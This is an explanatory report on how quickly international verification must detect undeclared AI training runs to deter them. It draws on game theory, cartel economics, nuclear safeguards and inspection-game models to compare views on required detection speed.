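# How quickly verification must detect secret AI training runs to deter them

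## What a secret training run is and why the time to detection matters

A secret training run is undeclared AI training that a rule either forbids or requires the developer to declare. Suppose countries A and B agree not to train any AI system above a set size. In January, B starts a larger run in a data centre that A does not know about, and expects to have a much stronger system by the following January. If A finds out in March, it still has time to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own programme. If A finds out thirteen months after the run began, the discovery may change nothing, because B already has the stronger system. If B expects A to find out by March and act on it, B may never start the run. Researchers disagree about how early and how likely detection must be to deter B.

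### Training, compute and the rules

A developer makes an AI model by training it. Computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a set of examples or score well on set tasks. The result is a file that the developer can copy and run on other machines, so seizing the chips after a training run has ended does not undo the run.

The word compute has two meanings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two countries, uses it to mean chips, data centres and electricity. It can also mean an amount of calculation, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training runs of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. A cluster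 of chips that performs 10^19 operations a second reaches that total in a million seconds, or about 12 days. A cluster a tenth as large needs almost four months. A cheater can therefore use a smaller site that is harder to spot, but the run takes longer, which gives the other side more time to detect it.

Governments worry about what an AI system can do, but nobody can measure that until training is over. Compute is easier to write into a rule because outsiders can track the chips, which are physical goods that cross borders, draw power and give off heat. Wasil and colleagues note that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre would give a rough estimate of the FLOP completed there, though perhaps one good enough to detect only large violations. They acknowledge that no single metric is perfect but still consider a FLOP threshold a fairly straightforward limit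 to set. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a limit that looked strict when the parties signed can become loose.

Some rules based on a compute limit ban any training run above it, while others allow the run but require the developer to declare it or obtain a licence. Most current laws on AI companies take the second approach in some form, with fines for developers who don't comply. An inspector can prove that a ban was broken by showing that a run exceeded the limit, but to prove a failure to declare, the inspector must also show that no declaration covers the run. Someone who breaks a ban wants a system that nobody is supposed to have, while someone who skips a declaration may only want to avoid scrutiny or delay.

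Compute reporting is also different from verification. Under compute reporting, the developer declares its runs or how it uses its chips. Under verification, an outside party checks what the developer is doing. Gan's main example, Plan A, includes both. In this scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025), written by advisers, notes that the EU, the US and China already have self-reporting requirements, but that these do not replace outside checks. A cheating developer would leave a secret run out of its declaration, and without outside checks only a leak or a mistake would reveal it.

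Verification requires inspectors to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and to look for hidden compute, meaning AI chips that a party holds outside the declared and inspected stock. Wasil and colleagues treat these as separate targets and review methods ranging from satellite images to whistleblowers.

### From the start of cheating to breakout

Four moments matter: the start of cheating, the finding, the response and breakout.

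*Detection delay* is the time from the start of the secret run until the other side has a finding it accepts. If an infrared image shows an unexplained hot spot, analysts still have to rule out other explanations, and then officials have to believe the analysts. Gan points to a 1989 US government assessment of verification for START, the treaty on long-range nuclear arms. The assessment treated collecting information, evaluating how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

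*Response delay* is the time from the finding until punishment, or a restarted programme, takes effect. *Breakout* is the point after which the cheater keeps its gain whatever the other side does. In Gan's main case, the lagging country cheats, and breakout comes when it reaches the level at which the leader stopped. Other possible definitions move the breakout date a lot.

The *response window* is the time from the start of cheating to breakout, minus the response delay. Suppose B would reach breakout at month 12 and A needs 2 months to respond. The window is 12 − 2 = 10 months, so A must accept a finding of cheating by month 10. If A accepts it at month 9, the response takes effect at month 11, a month before breakout, but if A accepts it at month 11, the response takes effect at month 13, too late to help. In this example, responding a month faster helps A as much as detecting the cheating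 a month sooner.

Research on verification has mostly dealt with detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, stops at detection and leaves open what response would follow. Wasil and colleagues also leave enforcement to future work. Gan includes the response and adds that setting an end date for a pause itself limits the exposure to a secret run. If A is due to restart its programme in four months anyway, a run that needs twelve months to reach breakout poses much less of a threat.

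### Why either side would cheat

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Gan's illustrative payoffs show this structure, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B complies | B trains in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
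| A trains in secret | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B complies, A gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1.0 by cheating and 0.6 by complying. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so without monitoring both train secretly and each gets 1.0.

To calculate the payoffs, Gan values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries split control equally unless one of them breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90 per cent if both pause, 80 per cent if one advances and 60 per cent if both do. A country's payoff is that chance multiplied by the value of survival plus its share of control, minus 0.8 if it advances or 0.2 if it pauses. Mutual compliance is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. No evidence guides the values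 for survival and control, as Gan acknowledges, so the order of the four payoffs matters more than their size.

Detection can make cheating less rewarding. In Gan's game, a country that learns of the cheating in time restarts its own programme, which lowers the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, the same as in an open race.

How much a cheater minds this depends partly on its discount rate, the rate at which it values later gains and losses less than earlier ones. A loss of 100 that arrives in a year counts as about 89 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a month, and about 56 at 5 per cent. Slow detection delays the punishment, so an impatient cheater cares less about it. Gan leaves discounting out of the main game and notes that including it would increase the monitoring needed for deterrence.

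### The chance of a finding in time

The timing of a finding depends partly on luck, so the models treat it as random. The simplest way to do this is to assume that findings arrive at a constant *monitoring rate* m, the expected number per month while cheating continues. The mean detection delay is then 1/m months.

The chance of a timely finding follows in two steps. Cut the months into very short intervals; in each one the chance of a finding is m times the interval's length. The chance that w months pass without any finding is the product of all the chances of escaping, which comes to e^(−mw). The chance of at least one finding within w months is therefore

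1 − e^(−mw).

With m = 0.1 and the ten-month window from above, mw = 1 and the chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. This is more than 50 per cent, even though the mean delay is also ten months, because the delays are skewed. Half of all detections would come within about 7 months, while roughly one run in seven would go undetected for more than 20. Doubling the monitoring rate raises the chance to 86 per cent, and halving the window to five months instead lowers it to 39 per cent. The chance depends only on the product mw, so a country that loses half its window has to double its monitoring rate to keep the same chance of detection.

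A constant detection rate is a convenient assumption, but probably wrong in detail. It implies that a run that has stayed hidden for nine months is no more likely to be detected in the tenth month than it was in the first. In practice, the rate may change as the site grows, employees talk, or inspectors visit on fixed dates. Gan's game also assumes that every finding is true, so it leaves out false alarms.

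### Deterring, stopping and assuring

People ask three different things of detection, and a system that is good enough for one of them can fail at another.

Verification deters a secret training run if B expects, before starting, to gain less from cheating than from complying. With a 63 per cent chance of a timely finding and the payoffs in the table, B can expect about 0.63 × 1.0 + 0.37 × 3.2 = 1.8 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so B does not start the run if it reasons this way.

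Stopping a run means catching one that has started despite the monitoring, perhaps because B's leaders misjudged the odds or wanted the breakout more than A supposed. The same monitoring is much less effective for this purpose, since the run still reaches breakout 37 times in 100. If A regards a breakout as a disaster and will accept only a 5 per cent chance of one, the monitoring rate must rise to about 0.3, three times as high. Gan also points out that monitoring sufficient to deter can leave a large chance that a run, once begun, succeeds. Wasil and colleagues say that verification should ideally give "early and reliable" warning, which is close to this tougher standard because it means detection is very likely and comes before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage.

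Assuring the other side means giving a country good grounds to believe that no run exists. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification mainly as a way for countries to keep shared commitments with greater confidence that others are keeping theirs. That confidence grows slowly when the only evidence is that nothing has been found. Suppose A initially sees a 20 per cent chance that B began cheating on the first day. With m = 0.1, that estimate should fall to about 8 per cent after ten months without a finding, and to about 3 per cent after twenty. But a run begun on the first day would have passed breakout at month 12. Assurance after that date is of little use to a country deciding whether to stay in the agreement, and a nervous country may leave even though nobody has cheated.

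### The situation in late 2026

No binding agreement between states limits AI training, so the treaty discussed above is hypothetical. But calls for various kinds of restraint have grown louder. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, cited their letter in August and recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. However, the US-funded broadcaster VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

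The talks between the two governments are narrower. After their summit in late September, they agreed to continue a dialogue on what Washington calls super intelligence and to open a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a notification mechanism was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. The mechanism was not yet working by mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Inside the United States, six companies have signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The milestones the White House announced on 3 December, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord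 on Thursday* (2026), cover outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews, not the size of training runs.

Governments negotiating a limit would find four views of how fast detection has to be. The first is that slow detection can still deter cheating between parties who expect to deal with each other for years, because a cheater stands to lose all later cooperation. A stricter view is that detection must come before breakout, because afterwards the cheater has nothing left to fear. Gan's game supports a third view, between these two, that detection need not be certain as long as it would come in time to act on. The fourth is that limiting hidden compute matters more than detecting runs quickly, because a party with very little of it cannot get far, however long its run goes unnoticed.

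## The view that a lasting relationship deters cheating even when detection is slow

A party that expects to deal with the same partner for decades has a lot to lose by cheating, even if the partner takes years to notice. Economists developed this argument to explain cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Where cartels are illegal, no court will enforce the agreement, so the members have to police each other. Two countries that agree to limit AI training would be in a similar position, because no higher authority could force either to comply.

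### How cartels police themselves

Each member of a cartel can profit by secretly selling a little below the agreed price and taking customers from the others. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated this mainly as a problem of detection. Once the other members learn of a price cut they match it, he argued, and the cheater's advantage disappears. A cheater who serves more customers is also easier to detect. If p is the chance that some rival hears about any one price cut, the chance that a rival hears about at least one of n cuts is

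1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 per cent, a firm that offers secret discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and a firm that offers them to 1,000 customers is almost certain to be exposed.

Stigler thought an agreement could survive slow detection. If members detect price cuts only slowly and incompletely, they can set a price not much above the competitive level, so that members gain little by cheating, or they can confine the agreement to areas where they can enforce it. By the same reasoning, a mild limit on AI training could survive slower detection than a complete halt could, because each party gives up less by complying.

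It's hard to know how well this works in practice. Stigler found the literature on cartels full of conspiracies that collapsed because of secret price cuts, but he also pointed out that successful conspiracies are less likely to be discovered. The comparison with AI also has a weakness, since a secret training run needs no customers. A price-cutter has to tell customers about the discount and then sells more than usual, and Stigler treated those extra sales as the basic evidence of cheating. Most of the benefit of a secret training run comes at the end, when the developer has a finished system to use, and by then it may be too late to respond.

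Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed what game theorists call a trigger strategy, which specifies when and how firms punish cheating. As Green and Porter (1984) summarise it in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, each firm sticks to its agreed output until the market price falls below the level that full compliance would produce. From then on, every firm produces whatever suits it best given what the others produce, and the cartel never re-forms. If the firms discount future profits slowly enough, none can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Most early work on repeated games ignored discounting, and Fudenberg and Maskin single out Friedman as an exception.

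Political scientists call this effect "the shadow of the future." Axelrod (2000) explains that even egoists have a reason to build cooperation on reciprocity when they don't know when their game will end. Gan cites 1985 work by Axelrod and Robert Keohane for the point that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake and are few in number. A pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. The United States and China also trade with each other and negotiate on many other issues, so a cheater could lose much more than the AI agreement.

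### How long cheating can go unnoticed

A little algebra shows how large this effect is. Suppose each country gets a benefit of C a year while both comply. A cheater gets a larger benefit, T a year, until the other side detects the cheating, which takes D years. The other side then punishes the cheater immediately, leaving it with only P a year forever, where P is smaller than C. All three benefits are yearly amounts, unlike the one-off totals in Gan's table.

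At a discount rate of r, a benefit of C a year for ever is worth C/r today. Cheating is worth T(1 − e^(−rD))/r for the years before the finding, plus P × e^(−rD)/r for the years after it. Multiplying everything by r, cheating does not pay if

T(1 − e^(−rD)) + P × e^(−rD) ≤ C.

Solving for D gives the longest detection delay that still deters:

D ≤ (1/r) ln[(T − P)/(T − C)].

With T = 3, C = 2, P = 1 and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the detection delay D can be as long as 13.9 years and still deter cheating. The cheater gains an extra 1 a year for 13.9 years and then loses 1 a year for ever. At 5 per cent, a loss 13.9 years away counts for half as much as a loss today, so the total gain and the total loss each have a present value of 10. If the response also takes time, the detection and response delays together can total at most 13.9 years.

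The 13.9-year limit depends heavily on the inputs. It drops to 3.5 years at a discount rate of 20 per cent. If the agreement is modest, as Stigler recommended, and cheating yields 2.2 a year instead of 3, the limit rises to about 36 years. If the other side can also cut off trade, so that P falls from 1 to −1, the limit rises from 13.9 to about 28 years.

A random delay leads to a similar result. Let findings arrive at the monitoring rate m, measured here per year. Cheating is then worth

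(T + mP/r)/(r + m).

The top line adds what the cheater gets now to the rate at which it falls into a punishment worth P/r. The bottom line contains both r and m because a year of later cheating counts for less if the cheater is impatient or is likely to have been caught already. Cheating does not pay if this is no more than C/r, which requires

m ≥ r(T − C)/(C − P).

With the same numbers, the detection rate m must be at least 0.05 a year, or one finding every 20 years on average. This average wait can be longer than the 13.9 years allowed for a fixed delay because the chance of being caught early, when the cheater loses a lot, more than makes up for the chance of being caught very late. The cheater's loss differs little between a finding after 40 years and one after 60.

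The required monitoring rate is proportional to the discount rate, r, so a patient government needs very little monitoring. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the average delay before detection could be a century. If this model described AI training, existing intelligence agencies would probably be good enough, and an agreement would not need intrusive inspections.

### Acting on doubtful evidence

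The calculation assumes that a finding is always correct, but a partner that does badly may have had bad luck rather than been cheated. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares a cartel member to a dice player who suspects that the die is unfair. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when the player would expect to lose 15 with a fair die, is weak evidence of an unfair one, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is much stronger evidence.

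Green and Porter modeled this problem as a repeated game. Their firms see only the market price, not each other's output, and the price falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all stop restricting output for a fixed period, then go back to cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if the added risk offsets the added profit.

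Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. Every firm knows that the others have not cheated and joins the price war anyway, because if firms ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. An AI agreement that worked this way could break down from time to time even if neither side had trained anything in secret.

Punishing for a limited period makes these mistakes less costly, but it also makes cheating less costly. If punishment lasts N years and both sides then return to compliance, the longest delay that deters is

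D ≤ (1/r) ln[(T − P − (C − P)e^(−rN))/(T − C)].

With the earlier numbers and a five-year punishment, the limit falls from 13.9 years to 4. Detection can still be slow by the standards of an AI project, but a two-year punishment would cut the limit to less than two years.

Noisy monitoring also changes what faster reporting achieves. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect. When it is noisy, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reporting make cooperation harder if the interest rate is already low.

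For example, suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 10 per cent of months if a country complies and in 30 per cent if it cheats. If the other side reviews the evidence monthly and punishes after a single alarm, it has a 72 per cent chance of punishing an innocent country within a year. If it instead receives one report a year and punishes only when there were at least four alarms, that chance falls to under 3 per cent, and it still has about a 51 per cent chance of punishing a country that cheated all year.

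If the two sides checked the alarms every month but waited for a fourth before acting, a country with no alarms by the end of September could cheat for the rest of the year, knowing that three more months cannot produce four alarms. Neither side can exploit the count if neither sees it until December. Better sensors help under either arrangement, so the result is a reason to avoid acting too often on thin evidence, but not a reason to watch less closely.

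With AI training, waiting causes a problem that these partnerships do not face. In the example with a twelve-month run and a two-month response, a country has to accept a finding within ten months, so a yearly report would be useless to it. The country then has to choose between acting on weaker evidence and paying for sensors that give fewer false alarms.

### Adding breakout to the repeated game

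In the cartel models, a cheater who goes undetected for a while still faces the same rivals in the same market afterwards. A country that secretly trains a much stronger AI system might not have to return to the old relationship. To include this possibility in the repeated game, let b be the rate at which an undetected cheater reaches breakout, and let B be the yearly benefit it then enjoys forever. This extension is an illustration developed for this report, not a published estimate.

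While the run is secret, either a finding or breakout can end the cheating phase. A finding leads to a future worth P/r and breakout to one worth B/r, so cheating is worth

(T + mP/r + bB/r)/(r + m + b).

Requiring this to be no more than C/r gives

m ≥ [r(T − C) + b(B − C)]/(C − P).

Suppose breakout takes a year on average (b = 1/12 a month) and is worth B = 6 a year, with the other numbers unchanged. The first term in the brackets is 0.05 a year and the second is 4, so m must be at least 4.05 findings a year. The permitted mean detection delay falls from 20 years to about 3 months.

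The next table gives the permitted mean delay for other values of the prize and of the time to breakout, with T, C, P and the discount rate unchanged.

| Yearly benefit after breakout (B) | Breakout after 1 year on average | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 months | 22 months | 4 years |
| 6 | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| 12 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |

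No evidence establishes the value of B, and the permitted delay depends heavily on it. If the advantage of breakout over compliance (B − C) doubles, the permitted delay roughly halves. But even in the top row, where breakout only makes the gains from cheating permanent, the permitted delay is far below 20 years.

Patience no longer does much to deter cheating. As r approaches zero, the first term disappears, but the second does not contain r and is unchanged. Detection could take an average of 3.00 months instead of 2.96 and still deter a perfectly patient cheater, a difference of about a day. Patience helped in the original game because a patient cheater cares a lot about being punished forever, but here it cares just as much about winning forever. If a secret run is mainly an expense until it succeeds, so that T is below C, the first term turns negative and a patient cheater needs slightly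 more monitoring than an impatient one.

Punishment still affects the permitted delay. If P falls from 1 to −1, it triples to about 9 months, because a cheater caught before breakout has three times as much to lose.

With B = 6, the cheater has to be about four times as likely to be caught as to break out, which means an 80 per cent chance that a finding comes before breakout. The detection delay that gives this chance depends on when breakout is assumed to happen. The 3-month figure assumes a constant breakout rate, which implies that some runs succeed within weeks, and that is unrealistic for a large training run. If breakout always came at exactly twelve months, a mean delay of about 7.5 months would be short enough. The 3-month figure is therefore probably too strict for a project that takes a year, although 7.5 months is still much shorter than 20 years.

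### Whether the game would go on

The repeated-game argument works only if the relationship has no known end. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter in a game theory textbook, explains that if both players know which round is the last, both will cheat in it because they have no later cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so they have no cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

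Proposals for an AI pause often have an end date, as Plan A does. An end date limits each side's exposure to a secret run, but it also leaves a cheater with less future cooperation to lose. The relationship may still deter cheating, because the two countries will go on trading and negotiating after the pause ends. The problem becomes serious if both expect AI to transform the balance of power soon and leave little of their present relationship intact.

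Governments can also have shorter time horizons than the countries they lead. Suppose a leader cares only about results while in office and has a 20 per cent chance of leaving each year. Adding this to a discount rate of 5 per cent gives an effective rate of 25 per cent. In the game without breakout, the longest mean detection delay that still deters cheating then falls from 20 years to 4.

Rapid technical change is a further problem. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, partly so that firms can reasonably have accurate expectations about each other. AI is far from stable at present. In Gan's calibration, installed compute doubles every six months even during a pause, so a run that was unattractive when the parties signed may be tempting two years later. A punishment that was severe enough at the start would then have to become more severe.

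Punishment also has to remain possible and painful, and after breakout the cheater may be strong enough to ignore it. Gan assumes that no punishment follows a late breakout, but does so to keep the game small and doesn't derive it from the model.

Even a punishment that would hurt the cheater may not last. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players may not carry out a threat that also harms the punisher, because both sides can gain by renegotiating after someone has cheated. In the example used here, permanent punishment leaves each side with 1 a year when both could have 2. A cheater who expects the other side to forgive it after two years will treat the threat of permanent punishment as a threat of two years of punishment.

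Finally, the cheater must not be able to win outright and so end the relationship. Gan cites work from 2000 by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, which shows that conflict can break out even between parties that understand each other perfectly, because an advantage won now also brings benefits later. A long future therefore makes both winning and cooperating more attractive. This matters less for ordinary cartels, since a firm that undercuts the agreed price rarely drives all its rivals out of business for good.

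Defenders of the repeated-game view can reply that AI leads may be temporary. If the other country catches up after a few years, it can punish the cheater then, so the game continues. Gan's calibration gives some support to this reply. In it, a lagging country that trains secretly from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the level at which the leader stopped. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40. The lagging country progresses slowly once it is ahead because it can no longer learn from the leader's work, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace.

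The reply changes the required detection speed a lot if it is right. Suppose the cheater enjoys B = 6 only until its lead disappears, and then suffers the punishment P = 1 for ever. If the lead lasts L years on average, it disappears at a rate of q = 1/L, and the whole sequence is worth as much as a permanent yearly benefit of

(rB + qP)/(r + q).

This can replace B in the earlier formula. For a lead of 20 years the permitted mean delay is about 8 months, and for a lead of 10 years it is about 17 months. At 5 years the sequence is worth 2 a year, the same as complying, and the permitted delay returns to 20 years. With a much shorter lead, a country with a discount rate of 5 per cent would not want a breakout at all, because a few good years would be followed by permanent punishment.

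Deterrence in this version again depends on how patient the government is. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the break-even lead is only 15 months, so an impatient government might cheat for an advantage it knows it will lose.

The reply also depends on the other country being able to recover and still being willing to punish the cheater years later. Gan's breakout payoff is instead based on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it before either side reaches the most advanced systems. If the cheater can use a lead of a year or two to cripple its rival's programme or force a settlement, B is permanent even though the technical lead is temporary. Relying on slow detection is therefore reasonable only if the country that falls behind could still catch up and retaliate.

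## The view that detection must come before the cheater can break out

Nuclear inspectors aim to give other governments *timely warning*, a finding that arrives while those governments can still stop a secret bomb project. They do not count on punishing the cheater years later, because a country that has built a bomb is much harder to punish. Wasil and colleagues find the same idea in a 1946 report by Chester Barnard, Dean Acheson and others on the control of atomic energy. On this view, detection must come before breakout, and how late a finding comes after breakout makes no difference.

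### How nuclear inspectors set a deadline

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to build them. It bases its deadlines for detecting diversion on a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. The *conversion time* is how long a country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon.

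In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA wrote that the time to detection should roughly match the conversion time, and set goals for each type of material. The table compares those goals with the quantities and conversion times in the glossary's 2022 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | 2001 detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
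| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are looser than the principle behind them. A country that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA's pessimistic assumptions about the cheater make this gap less worrying. It assumes that the country already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built all the non-nuclear parts, and it leaves out the time needed for transport and final assembly. But the conversion time also leaves out the time other governments need to respond. If they need a month, detection on the last day of the conversion time comes a month too late.

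The IAEA, too, accepted less than certain detection. In planning checks of nuclear accounts in 2001, it used 90 per cent as a high probability of detection and 20 per cent as a low one, and it usually kept the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less. It also accepted longer detection times in countries where it had concluded that no undeclared material or activities existed. The 2022 glossary no longer gives the goals in months and defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, which is closer to the response window used here.

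The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors and governments more time to detect cheating and respond, because its limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks postponed breakout. The Obama administration wanted Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year, up from two or three months. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer. The deal also required Iran to report a wide range of its nuclear-related purchases, as Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

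One more weapon matters much less when two countries already have large arsenals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated START. By March 1988, when the documents in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1989–1992, Volume XXXI, START I, 1989–1991* begin, George H. W. Bush was already receiving updates on how complicated verification was. A few hidden missiles would hardly change the balance when each side had hundreds, so the United States could take longer to find them. It would need to find a large hidden force while it still had time to build or deploy something in reply. The deadline for detection therefore depends on the size of the violation and how long the countermeasure takes, so it differs between treaties and can change during one.

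### Choosing when to inspect

Inspectors who know how soon they must find a violation still have to decide when to visit, and a cheater will try to work around their visits. Mathematicians began to study this problem as a game between inspector and cheater during the arms-control debates of the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey how the work later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

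Melvin Dresher's 1962 game is one of the oldest inspection games. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and catches a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens. In a version with one visit and two months, the inspector gets 1 point for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the other side complies. An inspector who always visits in the first month leaves the second free for cheating. The best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the visit for the second. If the cheater acts in the first month, the inspector expects 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 points. If the cheater waits, it can cheat safely in the 1/3 of cases where the visit has been used, so the inspector again expects −1/3 points. Otherwise the cheater faces a certain visit and complies, so an unused visit also deters cheating.

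Michael Maschler added in 1966 that an inspector can gain by announcing a plan and sticking to it. Suppose a cheater gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. It should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of a visit exceeds 20 per cent. An inspector who publicly commits to a 21 per cent chance, without revealing the dates, should get compliance. Without the commitment, the inspector would be tempted to skip visits to a site that seems to be complying, and the other side knows this. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) also evaluates routine inspections by whether cheating would benefit the inspected party.

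The test requires some idea of what a violation is worth to the party considering it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, point out that practitioners have never estimated these values for nuclear safeguards, so the study uses a simpler aim instead, which is to keep the time to detection as short as possible against a cheater who wants it to be long. A 1996 book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, which Gan cites, dealt with both deterrence and the timeliness of inspections.

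Harvey Diamond solved the basic version in 1982, in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*. The inspector makes one visit during the year, and a thorough check at the end of the year finds anything still undiscovered. If the cheater knows the visit will come at mid-year, it can start on 1 January or just after the visit, and either way it has six months before it is detected. Any other known date leaves a gap of more than six months before or after the visit.

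A random date does better if the cheater can't see the visit take place. Let h(t) be the probability density of a visit at time t, measured in years, and consider a cheater who might start at t or wait a tiny interval dt. Waiting normally costs the cheater dt of undetected time, because detection would come on the same date anyway. With probability h(t)dt, though, the visit falls within that interval. The cheater has then just avoided it and can continue until the end of the year, which is worth 1 − t. The inspector removes any advantage from waiting or hurrying by making the two effects equal:

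h(t) × (1 − t) = 1, so h(t) = 1/(1 − t).

Adding up this density from the start of the year gives the chance that the visit has happened by time t, which is −ln(1 − t). This reaches 1 when t = 1 − 1/e, so the inspector always visits within the first 7.6 months. A cheater who starts at that moment has 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months, before the final check. Starting earlier gives the same expected time before detection, because the inspector chose h(t) to make the cheater indifferent between those dates. Starting later gives less. Randomizing the visit therefore cuts the cheater's expected time before detection from 6 months to 4.4 without extra inspections.

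The inspector cannot improve on this, because the cheater can randomise too. The cheater can secure an expected 4.4 months, whatever date the inspector picks, by starting on the first day with probability 1/e (37 per cent) and otherwise drawing a starting date from a suitable distribution over the next 7.6 months. The inspector can easily carry out its own plan by having a computer draw a random number u between 0 and 1, then visiting at 1 − e^(−u) years. A draw of 0.5 means a visit after 4.7 months.

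Random dates lose their advantage if the cheater can see the visit. It could then toss a coin, starting on the first day if it gets heads and just after the visit if it gets tails. If the visit comes after s years, the cheater gets s or 1 − s years with equal probability, which averages six months for any s. The staff of a data centre would certainly notice inspectors, so random dates would help less with on-site visits than with methods that the cheater can't observe, such as informants or intercepted messages.

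An inspector can also miss a violation during a visit. If the inspector finds an existing violation with probability d, Avenhaus and Krieger's result for one random, unobserved visit is an expected delay of e^(−d) years. They describe stores of spent nuclear fuel with 80 to 190 sealed casks. An inspector there has two to three hours to check seals, which is enough for 24 to 36 seals at about five minutes each. If someone has broken a single seal, the inspector has between a 13 and a 45 per cent chance of checking it. The expected delay is 4.4 months if detection is certain, but 9.3 months if the chance of detection is 25 per cent.

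False alarms make much less difference in this kind of game. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, let the inspector raise an alarm by mistake, from which the operator learns that the visit is over and that it can safely start cheating. By their formula, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate with no missed violations adds only about a day and a half to the expected delay. But they assume that both sides can tell a false alarm from a real one once it has been raised, and two rival governments might not agree on whether an alarm was false.

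### Short average delays and fixed deadlines

Diamond's inspector tries to shorten the average delay before detection, whereas the timely-warning standard sets a maximum delay. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish these two aims, and the best inspection plan for one can be poor for the other. With two random visits a year instead of one, the expected delay falls to 2.6 months, which Avenhaus and Krieger note is shorter than the three-month conversion time they use for spent fuel. But a cheater who starts on the first day would have a 42 per cent chance of going undetected for more than three months, because the first visit can come as late as the fifth month.

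A regular schedule can even be better than a random one if the response window is long enough. Suppose it is seven months. A known visit at mid-year and a check at the end of the year would always find the run in time, because they are only six months apart. With Diamond's random date, a cheater could start just before the end of the fifth month, when there is a 54 per cent chance that the visit has already happened. If it has, the next check would come just after the window closes.

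An inspector who wants certainty therefore has to keep every gap between checks shorter than the response window. Checks that frequent meet the deadline without random timing, but surprise visits can still help. Baker lists short-notice inspections among the nuclear verification methods because they give a country less time to remove the evidence.

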